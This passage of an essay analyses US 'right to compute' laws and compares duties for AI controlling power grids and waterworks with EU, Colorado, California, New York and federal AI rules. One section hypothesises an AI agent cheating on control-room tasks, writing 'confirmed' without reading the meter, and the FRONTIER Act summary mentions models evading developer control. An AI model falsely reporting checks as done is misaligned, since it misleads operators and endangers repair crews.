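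Lawyers call the last requirement narrow tailoring. A rule can fail it by covering harmless cases, as California's SB 1011 did when its definition included reclosers. A rule also looks badly tailored if it omits equally dangerous cases, because the omission suggests that the government is not really pursuing its stated purpose. Montana's policy duty has that weakness, since it covers a learned battery controller but not a conventional program that could cause the same 3,000 MW swing.

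Most economic laws face a much easier test, called rational-basis review. A court upholds the law if it can think of any reasonable purpose the law might serve. *The Right to Compute* compares this to a vice president who upholds a manager's order to write every sales letter by hand, and makes up reasons for it because the manager has none. The essay argues that under Montana's test, lawmakers would have to produce evidence and consider less intrusive alternatives.

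The essay probably overstates how far the act binds lawmakers. Montana's act is an ordinary statute, and one legislature normally can't stop a later one from passing a conflicting statute. The act declares that the state constitution's rights to property and free expression include a right to use computers, but courts decide what a constitution means and may disagree. The test mostly constrains state agencies, cities and counties. Ohio's bill explicitly limits it to them, and Fleeson notes that the bill's definition of a state agency excludes the General Assembly. The Reason Foundation's *Ohio House Bill 392 would clarify the right to compute* (2025) nevertheless praised the bill's approach for making a legislature weigh the burdens of new rules.

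### How far the idea has spread

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative organisation that drafts model bills for state legislators, adopted a version of Montana's act in August 2025, four months after the governor signed the original. ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* repeats Montana's test almost word for word but drops the section that requires a risk management policy. It mentions such policies only in its list of compelling interests, so a state that passed the model unchanged would not require any company to write one. In a policy toolkit, ALEC (2026) puts the model first among its recommendations for attracting AI businesses.

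New Hampshire's House Bill 1124 has the same gap. The text in the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Detail* (2026) adds privacy to the rights on which the test is based and keeps the list of interests, but imposes no duty on infrastructure. The South Carolina General Assembly's *H. 4657* (2026) copies Montana's duty, including the odd requirement to develop the policy "after deploying the system". It uses the federal definition of critical infrastructure.

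| Text | Policy duty for infrastructure AI? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Montana's act | Yes | In force since April 2025 |
| ALEC model | No, only a listed interest | A model for states to adopt |
| Ohio House Bill 392 | Yes | A House committee approved it in June; it lapses if not passed this month |
| South Carolina House Bill 4657 | Yes | No recorded progress after January; the session is over |
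| New Hampshire House Bill 1124 | No, only a listed interest | The House passed it in March; the Senate sent it for further study in May |
| New Hampshire constitutional amendment | No | The House rejected it in January |

The New Hampshire General Court's *Relative to the right to compute* (2026) records that a House committee voted 15–0 for House Bill 1124 and a Senate committee voted 5–0 to study it instead of passing it. FastDemocracy's *Relating to the right to compute* (2025) shows that a House committee opposed the proposed constitutional amendment 17–0. The amendment would have bound the legislature, which an ordinary bill cannot do. In South Carolina, LegiPlex's *South Carolina House Bill H4657* (2026) lists no action after the bill's introduction.

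Ohio's bill has gone furthest of those still pending, but *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported in November that lawmakers were unlikely to pass any AI rules before their December deadline. The list of committee hearing witnesses in *House Bill 392* (Ohio House of Representatives, 2025) shows that supporters included the Ohio Chamber of Commerce and several free-market groups, and that the only opponent was the Alliance for the Great Lakes. The list includes no electric, gas or water utilities, although these companies would have to write the policies.

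### What its supporters argue

Barkley and Chinault are from the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology. They place the right in an American tradition of letting people own and experiment with tools, from the printing press to the personal computer, without asking the state first. They want the law to punish harmful conduct, such as fraud or sabotage, and to leave computing power alone. Their examples of an infringement include a family that needs special approval to run a powerful home server and a start-up that cannot release a product until it clears a vague licensing process. They also fear that broad rules on algorithms would accidentally cover farm equipment and logistics software. SB 1011's effect on gas shut-off valves suggests this fear is reasonable.

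Barkley develops the philosophical argument in the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025). On this view, a computer amplifies human thought as an abacus or slide rule does, so the act recognises an old right rather than creating a new one. Regulators could still act against a known harm if they had a good enough reason. Barkley argues that waiting until everyone understands AI before protecting its users would leave years of uncertainty in which governments could overreach.

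Business NH Magazine's *'Right to compute' bill passes House while proposed data center precautions flop* quotes a bolder comparison from Representative Keith Ammon, who sponsored the New Hampshire bill. Ammon thinks the law should protect any combination of logic gates, the basic components of a computer, as it protects any combination of letters. In Montana, Zolnikov spoke of "protecting freedom and restraining the government", according to Western Montana News.

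On infrastructure, supporters are more willing to regulate than this language suggests. Barkley favours a documented policy tied to national standards, because the standards can improve without a new statute. Barkley and Chinault also accept "human override mechanisms, and similar precautions" where AI is used in especially sensitive settings. They describe Montana's law as an example of risk management and human oversight, but the enacted law doesn't require oversight. They are therefore defending a stronger safeguard than Montana enacted.

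Their argument for a narrow duty can be put in four premises and a conclusion:

1. Lawful computing should be free by default.
2. A failure of critical infrastructure harms many people who did not choose the risk.
3. The danger lies in how a company uses AI, so the company that runs the facility is best placed to manage it.
4. A duty to write a risk management policy is the least restrictive means that works.
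5. Governments may therefore impose this duty, but not broader ones.

### Free by default

A presumption of freedom is easier to defend for a person with a laptop than for a grid company, which usually has a local monopoly and already needs official permission for much of what it does, from building lines to setting prices. Ammon's comparison with letters also fits poorly, because an order from the battery controller does more than express something. It moves up to 1,500 MW of power, an activity governments regulated long before companies used computers for it. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports a related criticism, that these laws are framed around individual freedom but might mainly help large corporations avoid state and local rules.

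A supporter could answer that the presumption only determines who must provide the evidence. A utility would still have to obey a well-founded rule, and lawmakers who had to justify SB 1011 line by line might have noticed the reclosers earlier. This is a good answer, but it makes the first premise less important to the argument. If a state can show that a battery controller endangers the public, it has a case for regulating the controller whether or not computing was unrestricted beforehand. The presumption matters mostly for the second half of the conclusion, which rules out broader duties.

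### Risks that people did not choose

This premise is the most secure of the four. If the example grid had to disconnect 1,500 MW of household demand, at 2 kW per home, 750,000 homes would lose power. The people in them did not buy the battery controller and may never have heard of it. Someone who tries an unreliable program on a home computer suffers most of the harm if it fails, whereas much of the harm from a grid company's failure falls on its customers.

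However, this argument supports a fallback duty for conventional software as well as AI. Homes would also lose power if a conventional program failed, as FirstEnergy's alarm program did in 2003, so a law limited to AI needs a further reason. Learned models are hard to test, which is a good reason to require special tests for them, but not to limit a fallback duty to AI.

People also don't choose to have an employer's software reject their job applications. Barkley and Chinault would reply that existing law covers unlawful conduct by employers, whatever tools they use. They could add that a blackout hurts many people at once and can spread from one company's equipment to another's. These effects justify giving infrastructure priority, but they don't show that infrastructure is the only use of AI with dangers on this scale.

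### The company that uses the model and the company that built it

How dangerous the battery controller is depends heavily on where it is used. The same model could run a single battery in a laboratory without endangering anyone. The grid company also knows things the developer may not, such as the size of its emergency reserve and who is on shift at night. These are good reasons to give the grid company a duty, but weaker reasons to exempt the developer from having one.

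Several companies might buy the same model, and their separate risk management policies could then miss a failure they share. Suppose five grid companies in one connected region share an emergency reserve of 1,500 MW, and each uses the same vendor's model to run 600 MW of batteries. Each company correctly concludes in its policy that the reserve could cover the loss of its own batteries. If a faulty update from the vendor then makes all five fleets drop from full discharge to zero, the region loses 3,000 MW, twice its reserve.

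Separate policies manage independent faults well. If each of the five fleets had a 1 percent chance of a serious fault in a given year, and the faults were independent, the chance of all five having one in the same year would be one in ten billion. But the chance of a fault in the shared model bringing down all five could be one in a hundred. A company cannot see this risk from its own records, and it may not know which models its neighbours use.

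The company also can't inspect how the model makes decisions. A developer may treat the model's training data and parameters as trade secrets, and even with full access, an engineer couldn't read the model like a conventional program. A small waterworks is even less likely to find a hidden fault in its chemical doser.

The best reply is that a company can limit a model without understanding it. If each of the five companies used a limiter that kept its fleet within 180 MW of what its old control program would order, the faulty update could cause a combined error of at most 900 MW, which the reserve could cover. The limiters would have to be independent of the vendor, and the old programs would have to work. This reply is convincing for the battery controller, whose output is a number that engineers can cap, but less so for the wildfire shut-off model. That model's most dangerous mistake may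 be a low score for a line that is about to start a fire, and no simple cap would catch it.

The third premise is therefore about half right. The company running the facility should set operating limits, organise staff and keep a fallback. The developer is better placed to test each version and to warn every customer when one finds a fault. A legislature could require that warning only for models sold to run critical infrastructure.

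The Reason Foundation objected that the vague wording on harmful AI-generated content in Ohio's bill could let the state punish an AI company for what a malicious user does with its model. This objection shows why supporters might resist a developer's duty. The concern is fair for deepfakes, but a battery controller can cause a blackout without anyone misusing it, since a grid company could follow every instruction and still receive a faulty update.

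### The least restrictive means that works

Montana's policy duty is mild. It has no deadline, reviewer or penalty, and a company could comply with a short document that changes nothing in the control room. This mildness undermines the claim that the duty reduces the danger, and if it does not reduce the danger, it cannot be necessary for doing so, however light its burden.

Supporters can point out that even if no official reads a policy, courts and insurers may ask for it. Managers who have to write down the largest change a model may order might also discover that nobody has set that limit. The cost would be low. If a waterworks with 20,000 customers spent 200 hours on a policy at $100 an hour, it would pay $20,000, or $1 per customer. An outage that cost each customer $50 would cost $1 million in total, so the policy would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of one such outage by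 two percentage points. A policy that staff copied from a template and filed away would not lower that chance at all.

Another objection is that existing rules make the duty unnecessary. NERC's mandatory standards bind grid companies whatever software they use. If those standards were enough, a state could not call another duty necessary. Montana partly accepts this objection by treating a plan prepared under federal requirements as compliance.

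The standards leave gaps, though, including most local distribution, waterworks, gas networks and the testing of learned models. A state could tailor its duty to these gaps and accept a federal plan only if it addresses the AI system's own risks. A large transmission company might then add a few pages on model testing to its existing plans. The state duty might be the only rule that covers a city waterworks' chemical doser.

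The two objections create a problem for the conclusion as well as for the fourth premise. "Least restrictive" is a comparison among measures that achieve the purpose. If an unchecked policy achieves little, the state can move to the next mildest measure that works, which might be a policy that states operating limits and that a regulator reads before the model goes into service. Supporters can still oppose a broader duty, but they have to show that a milder one would achieve the same protection. Even if all four premises held, they would not rule out every broader duty in advance.

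### What Montana's list settles

The act that the Montana Legislature passed gives four examples of compelling interests. One is ensuring that a critical facility under AI control has a risk management policy. The others concern fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances caused by data centres.

The first example treats a means as an end. People who depend on a power station have an interest in reliable, safe electricity, but no separate interest in the existence of a document. By calling the document the interest, Montana makes its own duty almost certain to pass, because a requirement to write a policy is perfectly tailored to the goal of having policies written.

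This probably means that a public body may pursue such policies without first proving in court that the goal is important enough. The legislature hardly needed this protection for its own statutory duty, since it could override its own general test. The list matters more if a city council or state agency wants to act. The word "ensuring" may also support some enforcement. An agency could argue that it can't ensure policies are written if nobody ever asks to see them, and that a filing requirement is therefore narrowly tailored. But it would first need legal authority to impose the requirement, and the act gives no agency that authority.

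The list doesn't establish that a policy prevents blackouts, because a legislature can define which goals count as compelling but not whether a particular document makes a battery controller safe. The list also doesn't show that stronger measures fail, because its examples are not exhaustive and the general definition covers interests "of the highest order in protecting the public", which should include a working power supply.

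Ohio's bill gives a better example, the "continued and reliable operation" of critical infrastructure, which is an outcome engineers can measure. The Reason Foundation asked for changes to the bill's interests in AI-generated content and data centre nuisances, but did not object to this one.

### Four measures under the test

The table lists four possible duties, which cover most of the range between doing almost nothing and requiring official permission. The test for each is whether it protects the reliable and safe operation of infrastructure better than any milder measure would. These are judgements on the merits, and a court could weigh the evidence differently.

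| Measure | Passes if | Fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | It sets limits and tests before use, and someone outside the company can check it | It changes nothing, or only repeats an adequate federal plan |
| Tested fallback | Losing the AI would endanger people or supply, and the company can choose how to replace it | It demands manual control of equipment that people cannot run by hand |
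| Approval of every action | The duty covers only slow, dangerous actions, and operators catch enough errors | It covers fast control, or every minor output |
| Licence before use | A failure could be catastrophic, and limits, trials and review after filing cannot contain it | A milder measure gives similar protection |

Montana's test applies to government actions that restrict the use of computing, so a duty to write a policy may not face it at all. If a company can run the battery controller while it drafts the policy, it has only a weak argument that the state has restricted it. Requiring the company to finish the policy first would restrict it slightly by delaying the controller. But that version is easier to defend as effective, because managers must set the operating limits before the model can send a bad order. The state could reduce the burden by exempting small systems that can't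 interrupt supply or hurt anyone.

A tested fallback restricts companies more, because they must maintain a second system and interrupt normal operation for drills. But a drill can reveal faults that don't show up in a written plan, such as new batteries that the old control program doesn't reach. The policy alone is therefore milder but gives less protection, as the state has to show.

The fallback duty passes most easily if the state lets each company choose between a conventional program, manual operation and a second, independent model, and lets it plan for reduced service where that is safe. A duty that literally required returning every battery to manual control would fail. If an AI system has no replacement, the duty becomes a ban on that system, and the state would have to justify it as a ban. A Montana agency would also have to address the history of the deleted shutdown clause.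 The legislature could avoid that problem by enacting a new duty itself.

A rule requiring human approval of every action fails this test for the battery controller, because it would in effect prohibit the system, while a limiter would protect the grid better and restrict the company less. The rule is easier to justify for the switching assistant, because its drafts can wait for approval and a mistake can kill a repair crew. Operators already approve switching orders, so the extra burden would be small. The unions behind SB 1011 also wanted to protect jobs, but under this test the state would have to defend a staffing rule by its effect on safety.

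Any approval rule would have difficulty meeting the "demonstrably" standard. Research on automation bias gives no reliable figure for how often professional grid operators reject wrong advice, so a company could argue that the state has not proved its case. Seeded errors could supply the missing evidence. If operators caught 90 percent of them, approval would have a measurable benefit, but if they caught very few, the state would do better to require automatic checks, perhaps with human approval only for drafts that those checks flag as doubtful.

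A state can meet the need for proof without waiting for an accident. Barkley recommends targeted safeguards "when harms are known", which could mean after people have suffered them. For the battery controller, a calculation or simulation can show beforehand that a full reversal would exceed the reserve. Although it can't show how likely the reversal is, it can justify an operating limit when the possible harm is large and the limit imposes little burden.

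A licence would face Montana's test, because the act names permits and tests among the government actions it limits. Barkley and Chinault treat licensing as one of the clearest infringements of the right to compute. Still, a serious argument for licensing is that a company that misjudges its own controller may discover the mistake only through a blackout, when an outside reviewer might have found it earlier. Governments license nuclear reactors for similar reasons, and NERC already requires certificates for people in certain control room positions.

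To justify a licence for the battery controller, a state would have to show that milder measures leave too much danger. The limiter keeps the controller within 450 MW of the old program's orders, which is well within the reserve. The company could also run a trial on a tenth of the batteries and file the results with a regulator that had 60 days to object. With those measures in place, a licence seems to add little, and it could do harm by delaying fixes. If the developer released a new version every month and the regulator took 90 days to approve each one, the grid company would always run a model about three versions old, even when a newer version corrected a dangerous fault.

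The case for a licence is much stronger if no independent limit can contain the model. That could happen on a future grid if only a learned model could coordinate all the small batteries, cars and heat pumps. A bad decision could then cause an imbalance too large for any reserve to cover, and later review would come too late. A licence could pass the test then, if the regulator had engineers who could judge the model. A regulator without them would probably base its decision on the developer's own paperwork.

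## How these duties differ from rules for AI in general

Even a licence for the battery controller would be a rule about one use of AI. Supporters of a right to compute worry more about broad regulation, which can take two forms. Some laws cover many uses of AI, such as hiring, lending and policing. Others put duties on companies that make general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can serve many purposes not fixed in advance. The most powerful of these are usually called frontier models. A utility that buys control-room software may come across both kinds of law, which deal with different dangers.

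### Laws that cover many uses

The EU AI Act is a general law whose list of high-risk uses includes critical infrastructure, employment, education, credit and law enforcement. Software that runs a power grid therefore comes under many of the same articles as software that screens loan applications. When technical standards ran late, the EU postponed the duties for the whole list to December 2027.

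In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The act required risk management programmes and impact assessments for AI that made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. Lawmakers had been working on a revision ever since the governor signed it, CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports. The act never took effect, as Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the act's starting date.

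Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that Colorado's new AI law applies when automated tools "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. The law requires transparency and documentation and gives consumers certain rights. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

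A Colorado utility may therefore have duties under this law next year when it uses software to help choose among job applicants, but it will have none for its battery controller, because a command to a battery is not a decision about a consumer. Colorado also dropped the old act's requirement for a risk management programme, the part most like Montana's infrastructure duty.

The replacement also changes who pays for harm. Under the old act's joint and several liability, an injured person could generally recover the whole loss from either the developer or the deployer. Now each pays only for its own share of the fault, and the developer is liable only for uses that it intended, marketed or agreed to by contract. If a state applied that rule to control rooms, a grid company that adapted a general chatbot to write switching orders might be the only one liable for the chatbot's mistakes.

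### Rules for the makers of models

The EU's rules for general-purpose models already apply, while its high-risk duties for AI that runs a power station are still a year away. Since August 2025, developers have had to document these models and give companies that build on them enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limits. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties with penalties since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus did not change that date, as Cooley points out.

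California's SB 53 became law in 2025 and has applied since January 2026. According to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, the law requires large developers to adopt protocols for catastrophic risks, disclose certain information about their models and submit reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

New York's RAISE Act is similar and starts on 1 January 2027. It applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, according to IRMI, a publisher of risk and insurance guides. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 116 days to do that much training. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the heaviest duties fall on large developers, which must publish and follow a framework for managing the risks of their models. Large developers are those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, a test that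 New York copied from California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that New York cut its maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. New York differs from California in letting a new office in its Department of Financial Services write further rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

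The federal government has so far relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Audits could make the accord more than a statement of good intentions, but a utility that relied on one of these companies' models could not enforce it.

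### The rules compared

| Rule | What triggers it | Who bears it | Status in December 2026 | Harm it addresses | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montana's infrastructure duty | AI controls a listed facility | Deployer | In force | Whatever the company's policy identifies | Nobody named |
| EU high-risk list, including infrastructure | A listed use | Mainly the developer, partly the deployer | Applies from December 2027 | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights | Mainly national authorities |
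| Colorado's SB 26-189 | A consequential decision about a consumer | Developer and deployer | Starts 1 January 2027 unless delayed | Decisions that consumers cannot understand or challenge | Attorney general |
| EU general-purpose model rules | A model's range of uses, with more duties for the most powerful | Model developer | In force and enforceable | Poor information and systemic risks | AI Office |
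| California's SB 53 | Training compute, with more duties above a revenue threshold | Model developer | In force | Catastrophes | Attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Training compute, with more duties above a revenue threshold | Model developer | Starts 1 January 2027 | Catastrophes | Attorney general |
| White House accord | A company's signature | Six companies | Signed on 29 September 2026 | Weak internal controls | Nobody: it is voluntary |

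Training compute is a poor guide to how much damage an AI system could do to a power grid. Suppose the battery controller is a network with a million adjustable numbers, trained on ten passes through a year of readings taken every four seconds. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per adjustable number per reading, or roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ in total. One of the chips described above would finish in half a second. New York's threshold is about 200 billion times higher. Learning by trial and error on a simulated grid would take far more computing, but even with a million times more, the controller would stay well below the threshold and could still cause a 3,000 MW swing.

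The frontier-model laws also define harm in terms that exclude most control-room accidents. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026, uses a definition close to California's. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a catastrophic risk involves at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped someone develop or release a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

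If a frontier model left the earthing step out of a switching order and two lineworkers died, the definition would not cover their deaths. It probably wouldn't cover a regional blackout caused by an ordinary mistake in an order that an operator had approved, either. Duties for AI that controls infrastructure have to cover both kinds of accident.

An attacker might use a frontier model to break into a utility that uses no AI at all. Montana's duty would not apply, because it binds only a company whose own AI controls the facility. SB 53 does at least require large developers of such models to have a plan for these dangers. The model-level laws and the infrastructure duties therefore overlap less than their critics tend to suggest, and a state could have both without regulating the same thing twice.

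The EU also shows that a duty can be demanding even when it is part of a general law. Its infrastructure rules require much more of a company than Montana's, which are the only rules of their kind in an act written to restrain regulation. A legislature chooses separately how many uses of AI to cover and how much to require for each. When a general law covers infrastructure, late standards or a dispute over hiring software can delay the rules for power stations. But a bill limited to utilities can also fail, as SB 1011 did.

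### The case for regulating the use

A rule for control rooms covers one use of AI, whereas a rule for a model has to suit all its uses. The same language model may draft a switching order for a grid company and a birthday poem for someone else. A control-room rule can require a check on the order's earthing step without placing any requirement on the poem, where a mistake is harmless. Specialists can also enforce control-room rules. An engineer at a utility regulator already knows what happens when someone opens an isolating switch under load. Staff at an AI regulator would have to learn this for power grids, then learn about the different hazards in hospitals and banks.

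The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that he favoured regulating AI sector by sector, according to the technology news site MeriTalk.

Barkley and Chinault go further and count some general rules as infringements of the right to compute. One is Colorado's original act, which in their view covered small businesses that merely used software to complete tasks. Another is SB 1047, a California bill that would have regulated AI models by their scale and training compute. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Barkley and Chinault accept that the bill's thresholds were meant for the largest developers, but fear that a state could later lower such thresholds until they reached ordinary users.

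Compute that only a few companies can afford today may be cheap in ten years, so a fixed compute threshold could eventually cover someone running a home server. Lawmakers can guard against this. The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official raise the thresholds by regulation, while lowering them would require a new law. It would also reserve the heavier duties for companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI development over three years.

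The stronger argument for regulating by use is that the model-level thresholds don't cover the battery controller. A state that relied on them would have no rule for a small model whose effect on the grid could exceed the emergency reserve. But a use-based law can also cover the wrong systems, as SB 1011 did when it accidentally included reclosers.

### The case for regulating the model

A flaw in a widely used model reaches every customer. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes an article in which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who wrote the FRONTIER Act, argue that the most advanced AI systems are "built in one state and used in all 50". They were defending national rules over state ones, but their argument also supports testing a model once, where it is made.

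Suppose 200 utilities use the same language model, and a thorough search for hidden faults in a new version costs $1 million. If each utility ran its own search, together they would spend $200 million and mostly repeat each other's work. They would also search badly, because they lack the developer's access to the model. A utility that found a fault could refuse to use the model or add a check around it, but could not fix the fault itself.

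A utility may also find it hard to tell how often a model cheats on its tasks. Two models might draft equally good switching orders in a demonstration but, as agents, cheat at very different rates, one in 1 percent of its tasks and the other in 20 percent.

In a control room, an agent told to confirm that a line carries no current might cheat by writing "confirmed" without reading the meter. At 40 such checks a day, the first model would skip the meter about twice in five days, and the second eight times a day. The difference would come from training that the utility had no part in. Caleb Knapp of the group Secure AI Now made a related point in support of the FRONTIER Act. In comments that Capitol Releases reproduces, he cited recent cases of misalignment involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, and the Chinese model Kimi.

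Supporters of use-based rules could reply that a utility can compare test results and pick a model that rarely cheats, and a good risk management policy would require this. But the utility can do so only if someone outside it has tested that version of the model, and an older contract may prevent it from switching. Requiring developers to publish such tests would make the utility's duty easier to carry out.

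Model-level tests are also limited because the developer does not know the grid company's network diagram or its rules for earthing a line. The developer can measure whether a model cheats, deceives or helps an attacker. But a model could pass every general test and still confuse two parallel lines at one substation, and the utility has to find that mistake itself.

### A model that changes overnight

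Suppose the grid company has built the switching assistant itself, on a general-purpose model that it rents over the internet. The model's developer then replaces it with a new version that is better at nearly everything but tends to write shorter lists. As a result, it sometimes merges two steps of a switching order, and some drafts leave out the earthing step. The share of wrong drafts rises from 1 to 2 percent. The developer doesn't notice, because none of its tests involve switching orders. With 14,600 drafts a year, operators who catch 90 percent of the wrong ones would miss about 29 a year instead of 15.

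In Montana, the grid company probably has no duty to respond. The act's natural-language exclusion most likely exempts the assistant, and even if it doesn't, the act does not require a company to review its policy after a change. Ohio's bill would exempt the assistant as long as it could only draft. Colorado's law would not apply, because the assistant makes no decision about a consumer. NERC's rules on configuration changes would apply if the model ran on the control centre's protected network, but a rented model usually runs elsewhere.

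The frontier-model laws place duties on the developer. California requires the developer to publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and the FRONTIER Act would require the same nationally. That report would cover the model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. A small update might not count as a substantial modification, and under the federal bill an official would first have to write the criteria for one. Even a thorough report would probably not mention earthing steps. New York's law puts no separate duties on deployers, as JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes, so it would not require the grid company to test the new version.

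In the EU, both companies would have duties, at least from December 2027. The model's developer must already keep its documentation current for companies that build on the model, although the Act does not require a month's warning before a change. The grid company built the assistant, so it would have a developer's duties if the assistant is high-risk, which is disputed. It would then have to monitor the assistant in service and judge whether the new model had substantially changed it.

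The exemption for systems already on the market ends when a system is substantially modified, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes, so the grid company could lose it because of a change that another company made overnight. The grid company might argue that it modified nothing itself, but the risk to a repair crew is the same whoever made the change. For a system that has already gone through the EU's assessment, the Act's definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the assessment foresaw, so a careful company would describe in advance how it tests each new version.

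Supervision would be divided too, with the AI Office overseeing the rented model and a national authority normally overseeing the grid company's assistant. If one company had made both, the AI Office alone would generally supervise them under the Digital Omnibus. This might speed up an investigation, since one authority could trace the missing step from the draft back to the model.

The grid company could look for the fault by giving the new version old maintenance requests and comparing its drafts with the correct orders, but a small test would often miss it. In 500 drafts, the old model would get about 5 wrong and the new model about 10, a difference that could be due to chance. If the company raised an alarm only at 10 or more wrong drafts, it would have a roughly even chance of noticing that the error rate had doubled. In 3,000 drafts, the old model would get about 30 wrong and the new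 model about 60, and the company would almost certainly notice. A large utility with 40 requests a day could run this test with 75 days of records, but a small one with two requests a day would need about four years of them.

The grid company most needs to be able to keep the old model until it has tested the new one. No law in force guarantees this, so the company has to get it by contract. A useful contract would fix the model version, require 60 days' notice of any change and let the company return to the earlier version if the new one did badly. A state could also require utilities to rent only models that come with such terms. This rule would govern use, but it would also affect developers, because those that wanted utilities as customers would have to offer the terms. It would also give small utilities bargaining power they lack on their own. The state would need an exception for urgent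 security fixes, which should not wait 60 days.

A grid company might also lose access to its model, because the bill *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and could last 45 days. It would normally also cover modified versions of the model, so the company could not avoid it by using a fine-tuned copy.

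The Secretary could limit an order to particular users or purposes, and could use that power to give utilities time to move to a fallback. But the July text doesn't require anyone to warn utilities, so operators might learn of the order only when the assistant stopped working. The bill would address a danger that no utility could assess, but utilities would still need a way to write switching orders by hand.

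### Federal attempts to limit state AI laws

All the state duties depend on Congress not overriding them. In November 2025 Republican lawmakers again proposed language to block the enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). That month 36 state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose a federal ban on state AI laws. In December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A White House framework for legislation also proposes to pre-empt (override) state laws (AGORA, 2026, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*).

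The privacy group EPIC contends that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This is generally right, because an executive order is not a statute and an agency can override state law only with power that Congress has given it. Congress could erase these laws, however, and a ban on all state laws that regulate AI would threaten Montana's infrastructure duty unless it included an exception.

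More recent proposals are narrower. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that it spared state laws on activities "upon or after deployment", including the use of AI systems. States could therefore still have required a utility to write a policy, train its operators or keep a fallback.

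The FRONTIER Act followed in July. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting, and transparency about catastrophic risks. According to the official summary, the clause is aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar measure in Illinois. States could still regulate how deployers and state agencies use AI, so Montana's duty would survive, as would new versions of SB 1011 and SB 833.

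Some cases are less certain. The bill counts any company that trains or owns an AI model as a developer, even if the model is only for its own use, and exempts companies that are solely deployers. A grid company that trained its own battery controller would be both a developer and a deployer. The bill's ban on state incident-reporting duties refers to safety incidents involving "an AI model", not specifically a frontier model. If a state required the grid company to report every dangerous order the controller issued, the company could argue that federal law overrides the requirement. The state could answer that it was regulating the controller's use, and that the section's headings refer to frontier AI. The state has the better argument, but a few extra words in the bill would prevent a lawsuit over the question.

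If a state required developers to warn utilities about faults, that duty could also be challenged. It would probably survive for an ordinary fault in a battery controller, because the bill's transparency clause covers catastrophic risks and its incident clause covers reports to governments. A duty to warn utilities about a frontier model's catastrophic risks would probably not survive, even though such warnings would be most useful for shared models.

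None of this is settled. The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. If Congress does not pass the bill before its session ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

State rules on AI in the power grid face an older federal limit, which would remain whatever Congress did about AI. Section 215 of the Federal Power Act lets states act to keep electric service safe and reliable, as long as they do not contradict a NERC standard. A state could probably require tests before a machine-learning model runs batteries, because NERC has no standard on the subject. It might not be able to require a person to approve every frequency order. If the delay kept a company's area control error outside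 its limit for more than 30 minutes, the company could not obey both the state and NERC.
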